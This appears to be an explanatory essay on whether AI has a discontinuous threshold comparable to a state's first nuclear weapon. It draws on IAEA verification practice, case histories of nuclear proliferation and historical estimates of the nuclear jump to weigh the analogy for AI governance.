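# Does AI Have a Threshold Like the First Nuclear Weapon?

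## The objection, and what nuclear inspectors count

Nuclear nonproliferation is the effort to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to states that do not have them. Its main agreement is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. States that join it without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any, and Article III requires each of them to conclude a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that they keep this promise. Some people who build AI want something similar for AI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has held up the IAEA as an example, and Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have called for an international regulator on the same scale. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, a research paper, goes further and suggests that a nonproliferation regime may be the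 necessary foundation for governing AI.

Critics answer that nuclear inspectors work to prevent one event, a state getting its first usable nuclear weapon, and that AI has no such event. AI systems improve gradually over many rounds of training, and no single round is the point at which a state first has "the AI".

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear past, found by searching academic databases, preprints and the web. Some discuss the 1940s, when scientists and governments first tried to control atomic energy. Others discuss deterrence and arms races, international bodies such as the IAEA, or safety rules modelled on those for nuclear power. Because Hatz picked works that use the comparison, the review shows how many purposes it serves but not what share of AI governance research depends on it. Hatz also lists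 the usual criticisms of the comparison: AI is a general-purpose technology, it is software and therefore hard to detect, private firms lead its development, experts disagree about its dangers, and it changes quickly. The list doesn't include the objection that AI's value rises without a jump, so that objection has probably had less scrutiny than the others.

### What the inspectors count

Nonproliferation verification means checking that states without nuclear weapons are not acquiring them, and much of the work is bookkeeping. Plant operators record the uranium and plutonium they hold. Inspectors compare these records with their own counts and measurements, and rely on seals and cameras between visits. An IAEA booklet from the early 1980s described the main purpose as assurance, meaning evidence that a state is keeping its commitments, and put deterrence second. A government that expects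 inspectors to catch it early may decide not to cheat, or may leave the treaty openly, which requires three months' notice and alerts other states.

Inspectors count nuclear material because getting it is the hard part of building a bomb. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, argues this in a background paper for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Panda writes that no one could have kept the physics of the bomb secret for long, but that only two isotopes of two elements suit the core of a weapon, and one of those elements does not occur naturally. A state can learn the physics from the open literature, but it still needs kilograms of the material.

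Nuclear inspectors count material in significant quantities, each of which stands for one bomb. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235. Below that enrichment, the figure rises to 75 kg because the state would have more work to do to make the uranium usable in a weapon. All these amounts exceed the critical mass, the least that can sustain a chain reaction, because they allow for metal lost in manufacture.

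The inspectors' figure depends partly on policy. The IAEA's own booklet acknowledges that its detection goals cannot be deduced from physics alone. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, and that if the IAEA did the same it would have to inspect about twice as often, on a budget that is already short. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, gives estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that an unskilled builder would need about 6 kg of plutonium for a 20-kiloton weapon and an expert would need 3 kg. There is a real physical threshold, but where it lies depends on who is building the bomb, and the inspectors' figure is a workable convention somewhere near it.

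"Timely" detection has a technical meaning too. The IAEA starts from the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn a given material into finished metal parts for a weapon if it had already built and tested everything else. For plutonium or highly enriched uranium in metal form, the IAEA puts this at seven to ten days. Oxides and other compounds take one to three weeks, material still inside used reactor fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three months to a year. If inspectors notice a loss later than that, the state may already have a bomb. The IAEA aims to find missing material before the first weapon is built, so it counts from when the material leaves its proper place and bases the frequency of inspections on the conversion time.

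Cochran lists detection goals of one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in used fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. Cochran checks the shortest conversion time against the Manhattan Project, where Los Alamos seems to have made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. A one-month goal is too slow by that standard and leaves diplomats no time to act. Inspectors also can't measure plutonium exactly. A small reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, might handle 80 tonnes of fuel a year containing roughly 800 kg of plutonium. An accounting error of 0.5 to 1% would be 4 to 8 kg, or half to all of a significant quantity. At a plant ten times the size, the same percentage error would amount to enough plutonium for several bombs. Nuclear inspection, which critics contrast with AI, relies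 on approximate numbers and late warnings, but it has worked tolerably because everyone agrees on what the numbers stand for.

### How an AI model improves

An AI model starts as a very large collection of adjustable numbers. In a training run, computers show it text, images or other data, compare its predictions with what the data contain, and repeatedly shift the numbers slightly to reduce the error. A long first run gives the model broad knowledge. Developers then refine it in rounds of post-training, where they show it worked examples, reward good answers and teach it to use tools. By early 2026, improvements were coming increasingly from this later stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on that year's international scientific assessment of AI. A finished model can still gain in capability, meaning what it can do as measured by tests, when someone gives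 it better software to work with or more time to reason. The company then trains the next model. The critics' objection starts from the fact that nothing in this process corresponds to a core going critical.

### The objection and its authors

The fullest statement of the objection is *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers by two specialists in military technology, Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They argue partly from AI's wide range of uses and partly from the difficulty of controlling its supply. Suppliers can withhold plutonium and enriched uranium. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but smugglers move them, competitors may learn to make them, and better algorithms can do more with fewer chips.

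Their other argument is about strategic value, meaning how much a capability changes what a state can defend, threaten or compel. They write that this is binary with nuclear weapons, because "you either have them or you don't", and even an old and crude bomb transforms a state's position. Aircraft carriers, machine guns and electricity never worked that way, and neither does AI, whose usefulness varies with how well it performs. They cite the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025 on Iran's enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow as evidence of what a first bomb is worth. But the example fits poorly with a binary view, since Iran had no bomb and its attackers were responding to how close it had come to one. Threshold states, which have no bomb but could build one fairly quickly if they decided to, are hard to classify as simply having or not having nuclear weapons.

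Horowitz and Kahn allow one exception. Superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, might give its creator a lasting advantage and so have a binary effect. They give this possibility little weight because they find the concept "ambiguous and unproven" and because AI would already have strategic value before anyone built superintelligence. The second reason is weak because years of steady growth in AI's strategic value would not be evidence against a later jump.

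*AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 AI Snake Oil essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, focuses more on what outsiders would be able to see. It argues that the bomb made sense as a goal for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt an explosion and because its effects on the world were immediate. Narayanan and Kapoor expect neither from artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks. Test scores measure capability, but power depends on what people allow a system to do, and new technologies have taken decades to spread through economies. Yet they too accept that if AI could improve itself without limit, there might be "some discontinuities in impact", and they want early warning systems for that case.

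Panda raises the possibility, as one scenario, that AI will have no "Hiroshima moment" and will instead spread as electricity and aviation did, reshaping war and politics over a long period. In another scenario, a breakthrough does occur, but news of it travels slowly. Even the first Soviet nuclear test, in August 1949, was hard to confirm. American aircraft picked up radioactive debris, analysts disagreed about whether it came from a weapon, and President Truman appears to have remained doubtful for years. Iskander Rehman calls this problem "threshold observability" in *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw?*, a November 2025 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Air filters could catch traces of a nuclear test, but Washington and Beijing are unlikely to have any instrument that can detect whether the other side has a superintelligent system or has begun a loop of self-improvement.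 Rehman expects "a delayed and iterative process of acceptance" even among people who observe the breakthrough directly.

### Four claims run together

The objection contains four claims: measured capability rises smoothly, strategic value rises smoothly with it, no observable event marks the crossing of a threshold, and a verifier therefore has nothing to count. People tend to accept or reject these claims together, but each can be true or false without the others.

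Plutonium shows how capability could grow smoothly while its strategic value does not. Suppose a state without nuclear weapons separates one kilogram a month. A plot of its stock is a straight line, and the eighth month looks just like the third. But at around eight kilograms, nobody can rule out a bomb any longer, and the state's neighbours have to plan for one. The next eight kilograms matter less because the state might already have a bomb, and they would hardly matter to a state with hundreds of warheads. The IAEA made this last point in a footnote to its booklet, observing that the loss of a single significant quantity could have considerable political consequences in a state without nuclear weapons and almost none in a state that has them.

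The example proves only that a step change is possible, meaning a rise in strategic value too large and too fast for rivals to respond to while it happens. Nuclear weapons have a step because a chain reaction can't sustain itself below a critical mass. Anyone who claims that AI has one too needs to identify a mechanism that would produce it. Smooth test scores neither prove nor rule out a step change.

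Whether a threshold exists is a separate question from whether anyone would see it crossed. Rehman's worry assumes there is a threshold to miss, so it counts against the idea that value rises smoothly, or at least doesn't support it. An unseen crossing may well be more dangerous than a visible one. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps traces much of the danger to the long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, when states are most likely to miscalculate. Nuclear inspectors have never relied on seeing an explosion, since by then they have already failed. They count something earlier in the process, and the lack of a visible event like Hiroshima does not by itself prevent AI inspectors from doing the same.

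The hardest of the four questions for a would-be AI agency is therefore whether there is anything to count, and Panda's case is strong here. The IAEA can use physics to say roughly how much plutonium is dangerous. Nobody can make a similar estimate for computing power, because data, training methods and system design also determine what a model can do. The compute thresholds that some lawmakers have adopted do not remove this difficulty. Baker (2023), whose work is included in Hatz's review, is more hopeful and argues that inspectors could make the problem manageable by concentrating on chips. Counting also does not require a threshold. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited the tonnage of aircraft carriers, which Horowitz and Kahn use as an example of a weapon whose value is a matter of degree.

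Participants in an expert discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought the risks of advanced AI would grow without any single milestone, as systems reason better, act more independently and contribute more to research. Others expect a threshold and have proposed three candidates. The first is automated AI research, in which AI systems do AI researchers' work with little human labour. This could give its first holder a growing lead over rivals whose progress still depends on how many experts they can hire. The second is a level of weapons uplift, the added chance of successfully making or using a weapon because of AI help, at which groups that used to fail begin to succeed. The third is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI that builds better AI in turn. This could lead to superintelligence "possibly before human beings even recognize it is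 happening", according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank.

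## Case histories: how states crossed the nuclear line

Horowitz and Kahn write that a state either has nuclear weapons or doesn't. If they are right, historians should be able to date when each state first had a usable nuclear weapon, and other governments should have noticed at the time. The first five nuclear powers fit this description fairly well, since each tested a device before putting weapons into its arsenal, but most of the states that came later do not.

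### From the Soviet Union to Pakistan

The Soviet bomb has a clear date: August 1949, when the Soviets tested a device without announcing it. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads a grant programme on nuclear weapons at Longview Philanthropy, recounts in the magazine Asterisk that an American intelligence report only months earlier had put the most likely date at mid-1953 and the earliest possible at 1950. Some officials in Washington doubted the evidence from the test's debris, but they were arguing about an event that had happened on a particular day.

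No single day marks Israel's crossing of the nuclear line. Robichaud writes that it secretly built a bomb in 1967. The political scientist Jacques Hymans, in *When Does a State Become a “Nuclear Weapon State”?* (2010), thinks that it has had operational weapons probably since 1973 and perhaps since 1967. According to Levite and Dalton's Carnegie Endowment study, *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (2026), American intelligence agencies believed by 1968 that Israel could assemble weapons very quickly by connecting the "last wires". Other governments had reasons to leave the question open. Hymans and Gratias, in *Iran and the Nuclear Threshold* (2013), describe a 1969 understanding between President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir that the United States would tolerate an Israeli bomb as long as Israel did not acknowledge it. Egypt, Israel's main enemy, largely took the official Israeli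 position at face value until the 1973 war.

India exploded a device in 1974 and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The yield was disappointing, perhaps two to four kilotons, and Hymans reports that Indian scientists considered another test technically necessary before the country could adopt weapons. Levite and Dalton think that India decided to manufacture weapons only in the late 1980s or early 1990s. India tested again in May 1998, this time declaring itself a nuclear power, but needed about another year of work to have a usable force. The first explosion therefore came more than a decade before the weapons. Other governments still reacted quickly to the 1974 test. Within a year the CIA had listed ten more countries that might follow, and exporting states began to agree on limits to nuclear sales.

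In 1977, the Soviet Union and the United States discovered that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert, although it had not yet produced any highly enriched uranium for a bomb. South Africa gave up the test under pressure from both countries, but it later built six warheads in secret and dismantled them in 1989. It may also have exploded a nuclear device in the South Atlantic in 1979. American officials argued about this at the time without settling it, but Hymans and Gratias find considerable circumstantial evidence that it did.

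Pakistan seems to have begun making weapons in the early 1990s, but it kept the nuclear cores, the warheads and the delivery vehicles apart. Many writers date its bomb to 1990. Hymans and Gratias disagree, partly because Pervez Musharraf, a former president, said that Pakistan had no operational weapons until about a year after its tests of May 1998. The physicist Samar Mubarakmand recalled that Pakistan could have stayed silent, as Israel had, if the scientists had been sure of their design. In 2010 Hymans counted Pakistan as a state that had likely adopted weapons without testing them, but in 2013 he and Gratias concluded that only Israel had done so.

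The gap between the earliest and latest plausible dates for crossing the nuclear line is about six years for Israel, nine for Pakistan and 25 for India. Some of this uncertainty comes from secrecy, and historians may reduce it as archives open. But for India and Pakistan, part of it exists because each country acquired a device, a reliable weapon and a usable force at different times.

### Japan, Iran and breakout time

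Japan has had many of the technical abilities needed to make nuclear weapons since the 1970s, above all the ability to separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. Levite and Dalton estimate that it could probably develop the weapons within months, though they see little public evidence of any plan to do so. Hymans and Gratias count thousands of significant quantities of nuclear material produced by Japan, but they regard it as securely non-nuclear because its political institutions would obstruct any quick decision to turn that material into bombs.

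Iran's enemies have had little trust in it, and the argument about Iran has largely been about breakout time, the time between deciding to break a limit and having what the limit forbids. For nuclear weapons, analysts usually define this as the time needed to produce one significant quantity of weapons-usable material. Breakout time shrinks quickly as a country's uranium becomes more enriched. About seven of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235. Reaching 20% uranium-235 means removing about 965 of the other atoms. Going from 20% to 60% means removing about 23 more, and going from 60% to 90%, the usual weapons grade, means removing only about four more.

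When Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran was the only state without nuclear weapons that was enriching uranium to 60%. It had 440.9 kg at that level, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). That much contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities, which agrees with IAEA head Rafael Grossi's estimate that it could supply up to ten bombs. Grossi added that this did not mean Iran had a bomb. A new war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News's *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

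Since June 2025 the IAEA has been unable to check Iran's stock of enriched uranium, which it is supposed to do every month under its guidelines. It also doesn't know the location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors had planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. The head of the CIA says the United States knows exactly where the enriched uranium is, according to i24NEWS's *CIA chief* (2026). That may be true, but without independent inspections, other governments have to take it on trust.

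### Four markers of possession

Writers on proliferation have used at least four markers to decide when a state has the bomb, and these give different answers. If the marker is a test, India became a nuclear power in 1974 and Israel may never have become one. If it is a significant quantity of fissile material, Japan crossed the line long ago. If it is finished components, Pakistan crossed in the early 1990s. Levite and Dalton lean towards this last marker because they think a state that has made its cores and weapon parts has arguably passed the threshold, even if it has not assembled them.

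A public declaration is the easiest marker to observe and to fake. Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, came close to making one in February 2024. He compared nuclear weapons to a car and said Iran had made the engine and the gearbox, each for its own purpose. North Korea declared itself a nuclear power before its first test, which largely failed.

Hymans defends using a nuclear test as the threshold. An explosion is public, hard to dispute, and close to what most people mean by "going nuclear", a sudden change in a state's position. Article IX of the NPT also uses this marker, defining a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a device before 1 January 1967. Hymans admits that a test usually comes before a state has weapons its military can use, and that experts tend to doubt a device that yields less than about six kilotons. A state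 can also build a bomb without testing the design, as the United States did with the uranium bomb it dropped on Hiroshima.

The case for using the significant quantity as the threshold goes back to 1979, when the strategist Albert Wohlstetter and two colleagues argued that a state able to use a nuclear weapon within days or hours in effect has one, because nobody else would have time to respond. On this argument, governments should act while the material can still be counted, since later steps are easier to hide.

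Hymans's main example is North Korea. In November 1993 American intelligence agencies judged it more likely than not that North Korea had one or two nuclear weapons, because they believed it had enough plutonium. By 2002 the CIA was telling Congress without qualification that it had them. North Korea's first test, in October 2006, yielded less than a kiloton, the weakest first test by any state. Documents it handed over in 2008 suggested that it had removed no plutonium from its reactor before 1992. If so, the agencies had overestimated its plutonium, though by how much is uncertain, because Robichaud writes that IAEA inspectors found in the 1990s that North Korea had secretly extracted some. Either way, the failed test is evidence that the agencies were wrong to treat having the material as equivalent to having the bomb.

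Hymans also worries that if governments treat a stock of plutonium as a bomb, the status of a nuclear power will become easier to get, and more states may want it. States like Japan might accept that status even though they had never chosen it.

If a state has not tested but its military runs the programme and has a significant quantity, he would put an asterisk beside its non-nuclear status to show less than full confidence in it. He argues that soldiers value surprise more than civilians do and may accept an untested weapon to get it. Of the ten states he counts as having crossed the line, all four with civilian programmes tested first, compared with three or possibly four of the six with military ones.

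Jacqueline Shire, a former State Department official, agreed with Hymans's conclusion but questioned some of the reasoning in a reply, *A Nuanced Approach to Nuclear Weapons Analysis* (2010). She argued that ten states are too few to support much of a pattern. She also thought the division between civilian and military programmes fits Iran poorly, because a civilian agency enriched the uranium but the IAEA had found links to military bodies. Finally, she suggested that Israel's example might attract Iran more than Hymans supposed, since Iran could hope that a secret arsenal would bring it regional power, while a test would guarantee isolation and war.

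### Two red lines for Iran

Hymans and Gratias examined that last possibility by comparing two leaders' red lines. President Obama said that the United States would not accept an Iranian nuclear weapon. Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu wanted to stop Iran earlier, before it could build one. In September 2012 he drew a line across a cartoon bomb at the United Nations, and Israeli officials said the line represented 240 kg of uranium enriched to 20%. With that much, Iran would have needed one to two months to make a significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium.

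The two lines rest on different forecasts of how Iran would behave. Obama's makes sense if Iran would test a bomb before relying on it, because foreign intelligence would probably see the preparations and a worldwide network of sensors would detect the explosion. If Iran might assemble weapons in secret, Netanyahu's line makes sense. Robert Gates, a former US defence secretary, had pointed out that waiting was a problem because nobody could easily verify that a state on the threshold had not assembled a bomb.

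Hymans and Gratias side with Obama. They argue that Israel could keep an untested arsenal because it had disciplined state institutions, American cooperation, no nuclear rival in the region, and excellent scientists with access to French test data. Iran had none of these advantages. They also counted 35 Iranian tests of medium-range missiles and space rockets between 1998 and late 2012, most of which Iran confirmed. Israel seems to have tested no ballistic missile from its own territory until 1987, nearly twenty years after it first deployed them. They reason that a government that tests its missiles as often as Iran does would also want to test its bomb.

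The missile count is indirect evidence. Hymans and Gratias point out that sanctions and threats of attack had not slowed the launches. But Iran may have judged that its enemies would tolerate a missile test but not a nuclear one. Later events have not settled the question, since Iran has not tested a nuclear device and nobody has shown that it has built one.

These cases show which markers governments act on. Levite and Dalton recount that Iran went well past 20% enrichment while Israeli leaders debated and held back. Israel attacked in June 2025 only after apparently concluding that Iran was moving beyond the threshold, which in their view it had reached a few years earlier. In October 2026, US Vice President JD Vance said that Iran must make a "meaningful" reduction in its enrichment capacity to end the war, as Murphy reported in *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (2026).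 That demand concerns the ability to make enriched uranium, which comes before having a stockpile and well before a test.

### The threshold as a place to stay

Levite and Dalton argue that the nuclear threshold can be a lasting position with its own uses, whereas most earlier writers had treated it as a stage that states pass through. They count a state as at the threshold if it could have its first nuclear device about three to six months after deciding to build one. Such a state can bargain over its restraint, reassure both hawks and doves at home, or warn enemies that an attack would push it closer to building a weapon.

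The position is also legal or nearly legal. The NPT forbids states without nuclear weapons to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them but doesn't define "manufacture". The negotiators understood this gap, and it helped them win over states that would give up weapons only if they kept the option of building them in an emergency.

Levite and Dalton place the threshold on a rough scale:

| Status | What the state has | Time to a weapon |
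|---|---|---|
| Latency | General technical capacity with no weapons purpose | More than two years |
| Hedging | An option to build weapons, created on purpose and reversible | More than six months |
| Threshold | Programmes for fissile material, basic weapon design and delivery | Three to six months |
| Device nearly ready | Separate components and an improvised means of delivery | Weeks |
| Weapons almost ready | Cores and explosive packages, kept apart | Hours to days |
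| Deliverable weapons | Assembled warheads on delivery vehicles | Ready |

The scale combines capability with intent, and these don't always rise together. Japan has the intent of a latent state, as far as anyone can tell, but Levite and Dalton put it months away from a bomb, which is closer to the timing of a threshold state. A single number for Japan's distance from the bomb would hide this mismatch between capability and intent, which matters most in its case.

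Under their definition, a threshold state works on five attributes: fissile material; weapon design and integration; delivery vehicles; militarisation, meaning the training, command procedures and security that armed forces need to handle the weapons; and a policy for using its threshold status without building weapons. A state can be far ahead in one and behind in another. For example, a state with a large stock of nearly weapons-grade uranium might be months from a crude device but much further from a warhead that fits on a missile.

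Estimates of how close a state is to a bomb differ partly because the most common measure covers only the production of fissile material. Analysts favour it because production is a bottleneck they can observe and count, and the IAEA's mandate is limited to fissile material and related activities. Even this estimate depends on the scenario. A state that breaks out openly can run its declared plants at full speed, while one that tries to "sneak out" would presumably need longer, though outsiders would find it very hard to say how much longer.

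People also bring different biases to the evidence. Scientists inside a programme know its condition but have usually never built a bomb, so they may underestimate the remaining work. They may also tell their leaders what the leaders want to hear, as Iraqi scientists apparently did when they promised Saddam Hussein progress that was not technically feasible. Foreign experts tend to come from established nuclear powers and judge by their own countries' practice, which may be decades old and more cautious than that of a state in a hurry. Politicians may then exaggerate or downplay the findings for their own reasons.

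Once a state is at the threshold, the dispute shifts from its equipment to its intentions. Levite and Dalton observe that under President Biden, American assessments of Iran came to depend on how analysts read the Iranian leadership. Strikes in February 2026 killed Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and American intelligence agencies believe that his son and successor, Mojtaba, is more interested in a nuclear weapon than his father was, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons*. Such a change could bring a bomb closer even if Iran added no centrifuges.

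### What the cases do to the contrast with AI

States approached the bomb gradually, and experts still disagree about when several of them became nuclear powers. That weakens the contrast Horowitz and Kahn draw between AI and nuclear weapons. Governments have spent decades dealing with almost-nuclear states, using disputed intelligence and without agreeing on what event would mark the crossing. If AI capability also rises without a visible break, it resembles nuclear proliferation more than the critics allow.

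Nuclear inspectors could measure a state's progress in kilograms, even when they knew little about its weapon designs or its leaders' plans, because every route to a bomb required plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Before June 2025, governments that argued bitterly about Iran's intentions could work from the same measurements of its stockpile. Levite and Dalton warn that tracking material may provide less warning in future, because enrichment technology has spread and states can hide plants more easily than the NPT's negotiators imagined. For AI, Robichaud suggests that computing power is the most likely bottleneck, since outsiders can locate large clusters of servers, but he adds that it is hard to tell whether anyone is using them for good or ill.

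A working bomb also differs from a nearly finished one, although some leaders have thought the difference small. Levite and Dalton repeat a remark attributed to Israeli leaders that a bomb only "a screwdriver away" deters almost as well as one on display. There are reasons to doubt this. Pakistan's scientists did not trust their design until they had tested it, and North Korea's first device largely failed. Iran had enough material for ten bombs, and its enemies attacked it twice. Levite and Dalton suggest that Iran's leaders may now contrast their country's fate with North Korea's.

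The difference between nearly having a nuclear weapon and having one is physical. However close a state has come, it cannot destroy a city with a nuclear weapon until it has a device that works. That change is just as large when the approach to it is long and unclear, and a similar approach in AI would not be evidence against a threshold there.

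## Historical measurements: what a first bomb added

A nuclear weapon can destroy a city, but so could a fleet of bombers carrying incendiaries, as the American raid on Tokyo showed in March 1945. How much the first bomb added depends on whether one measures its explosive power, its cost or the influence it gave its owner over other states.

### Energy per kilogram

AI Impacts is a group that studies past technologies for evidence about AI. In *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2014), it tried to measure the jump in explosive power. It compared explosives by the amount of TNT needed to match one kilogram of each, using figures from gunpowder, the earliest known explosive, to hexanitrobenzene, the strongest before the bomb. It assumed that explosives had improved by a constant percentage each year. At that rate, reaching the power of Fat Man, the bomb dropped on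 Nagasaki, would have taken about 7,000 more years.

Katja Grace, who leads the group, writes in the blog post *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015) that nobody in 1940 had made an explosive even twice as effective as TNT, and that by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about eleven doublings, so the 7,000-year figure implies that explosives had been doubling in strength roughly once every 630 years.

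The exact number of years means little, because it comes from extending a trend based on a handful of explosives far beyond anything chemistry could have reached. But the jump is still more than 3,000 years if AI Impacts assumes a straight-line trend or leaves out gunpowder. The comparison also slightly understates the jump, because Fat Man's weight includes its casing and machinery while the conventional figures cover only the explosive.

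Grace argues that the need for a critical mass explains very little of this jump. Older explosives also depended on chain reactions, though chemical ones. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy, and nothing in nature falls between the two. Physicists discovered fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Even if bombs had grown steadily stronger over those years, each year would have equaled roughly a thousand years of ordinary progress. Grace sees no obvious equivalent in AI to this gap between two sources of energy.

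The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives the chain reaction a larger role in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*. The chain reaction makes cheap, weak nuclear weapons hard to build, so states could not start with poor ones and improve them gradually. AI developers can build weak models first and improve on them, and they sell small, cheap models alongside their best ones.

### Energy per dollar

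The bomb looks much less impressive when measured by energy per dollar. AI Impacts takes the price of an early bomb from a conversation before the Nagasaki mission, when an admiral asked the pilot, Charles Sweeney, if he knew what the bomb cost and Sweeney answered, "About $25 million." That is about $335 million in 2014 dollars, or $16,750 per ton of TNT for a yield of 20,000 tons. TNT itself cost about $10,400 a ton in 2014 dollars, based on a price quoted in Congress around 1920. On these figures, the bomb cost about 60% more than the same energy in TNT.

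The first bombs compare far worse with TNT on price when development is included. The United States spent at least $20 billion in 2014 dollars on the Manhattan Project and had built nine bombs by the end of its 1946 tests at Bikini Atoll. Their combined yield was equivalent to 180,000 tons of TNT, so they cost about $111,000 per ton of yield, more than ten times the price of a ton of TNT.

These estimates are rough. It is unclear from Sweeney's answer whether $25 million was the cost of one more bomb or included a share of the factories. The TNT price leaves out casings and fuses, and ammonium nitrate, another common ingredient of wartime bombs, cost about half as much for the same energy. AI Impacts calls its evidence on cost weak and could not measure a discontinuity without a long series of prices, but it found no sign of a sudden gain. The large savings came later. An American plan reported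 in 2013, for 3,000 weapons at $60 billion, works out at roughly $400 a ton.

Energy is only a means to destruction, so Christiano also compares the cost of killing people with nuclear weapons and with firebombing. He takes from a thesis an estimate of £5,000 for each person killed by firebombing, which he tentatively converts to $10,000, and assumes that each nuclear weapon kills about 100,000 people. On those figures, killing as many people as the two bombs did would have cost about $2 billion by firebombing. The Manhattan Project cost between $1.5 billion and $1.9 billion in wartime dollars, after reversing AI Impacts' inflation adjustment. The two methods therefore cost about the same, even with the whole project's cost assigned to two bombs. Christiano estimates that by 1950, when the United States had more than 100 bombs, nuclear weapons were about ten times cheaper than firebombing.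 The conversion from pounds could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but even then the change in cost in 1945 would be much smaller than the jump in energy per kilogram.

| Measure | Conventional bombing | First nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive power per kilogram (TNT = 1) | Less than 2 | About 4,500 |
| Cost per ton of TNT equivalent, one more bomb (2014 dollars) | $10,400 | $16,750 |
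| The same, with development | $10,400 | $111,000 |
| Cost per death, with development (wartime dollars) | About $10,000 | About $7,500 to $10,000 |
| Aircraft needed to carry the explosive | Many | One |

Whether nuclear weapons look like a sudden break therefore depends on the quantity measured. In a second post, *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, Grace (2015) discusses two possible reasons why cost might change more smoothly than power. The first is that people usually adopt a technology as soon as it is worth the money, when it is only slightly better value than what they already have. Grace doubts that this explains the bomb, because most physicists had not thought it possible a few years earlier, so nobody had been waiting for the price to fall. Grace prefers the second explanation, that people work hardest on the measures they care about most and so find many small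 improvements in them.

On that view, progress should look smoother the closer a measure comes to what people want. But Grace thinks nuclear weapons may be an exception, because one aircraft could do the work of many, and aircraft and their crews cost much more than bombs. A reader of Christiano's post suggested measuring the time needed to destroy each target, since firebombing took a campaign and a nuclear attack took one mission. The effect of a technology also depends on its use. Christiano points out that nuclear power uses the same physics but doesn't seem to have caused a major break, presumably because a power station needs light fuel less than a bomber does.

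### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only state with nuclear weapons for just over four years. *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* (Gartner) lists six American bombs in 1945, 11 in 1946, 32 in 1947, 110 in 1948 and 235 in 1949. The military history website Weapons and Warfare gives only 13 for 1947 and about 50 for late 1948. Official totals for 1946 to 1961 stayed secret until the energy secretary released them in 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013). Some of the disagreement may also come from differences in what counts as a bomb. In April 1947 the stockpile probably contained parts for seven bombs, none fully assembled.

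The United States was also short of bombers that could carry atomic bombs. Weapons and Warfare reports that in late 1948 the air force had 60 modified for the purpose. Their crews would have needed five or six days to leave their base in New Mexico, collect the bombs from another site and reach a forward base. By then the Soviets might have won a war in Europe and prepared their defences against bombers flying without fighter escort.

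Washington used the bomb to compel Japan, which surrendered within days of the attack on Nagasaki, though it was already losing the war. Washington had much less success with the Soviet Union. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put the world's atomic resources, including American bombs, under an international authority. The talks stalled over Soviet objections to verification. In *Tempting Fate*, a book on why states without nuclear weapons confront states that have them, Avey (2019) cites the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 as a direct challenge to the American monopoly. The blockade lasted nearly a year before an airlift defeated it, although the American bomb may have helped deter the Soviets from shooting down the aircraft.

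Christiano's best guess is that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons was a decisive strategic advantage and a two-year lead would not have been. He thinks the United States could probably have stopped the Soviet Union from building a bomb but chose not to press its advantage. Some people wanted it to, including the mathematician John von Neumann, an adviser to the defence think tank RAND Corporation, who favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a nuclear arsenal.

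Christiano's post is a short set of estimates, which he asked readers to correct. Several replied that the early stockpile of a few dozen bombs was too small to cripple Soviet industry or stop the Soviet army from invading Western Europe. They also argued that slow bombers would have struggled against the new jet fighters, and that American planners did not know where much of the Soviet nuclear programme was. A president also could not have planned around the monopoly lasting only four years, because American intelligence had expected it to last longer.

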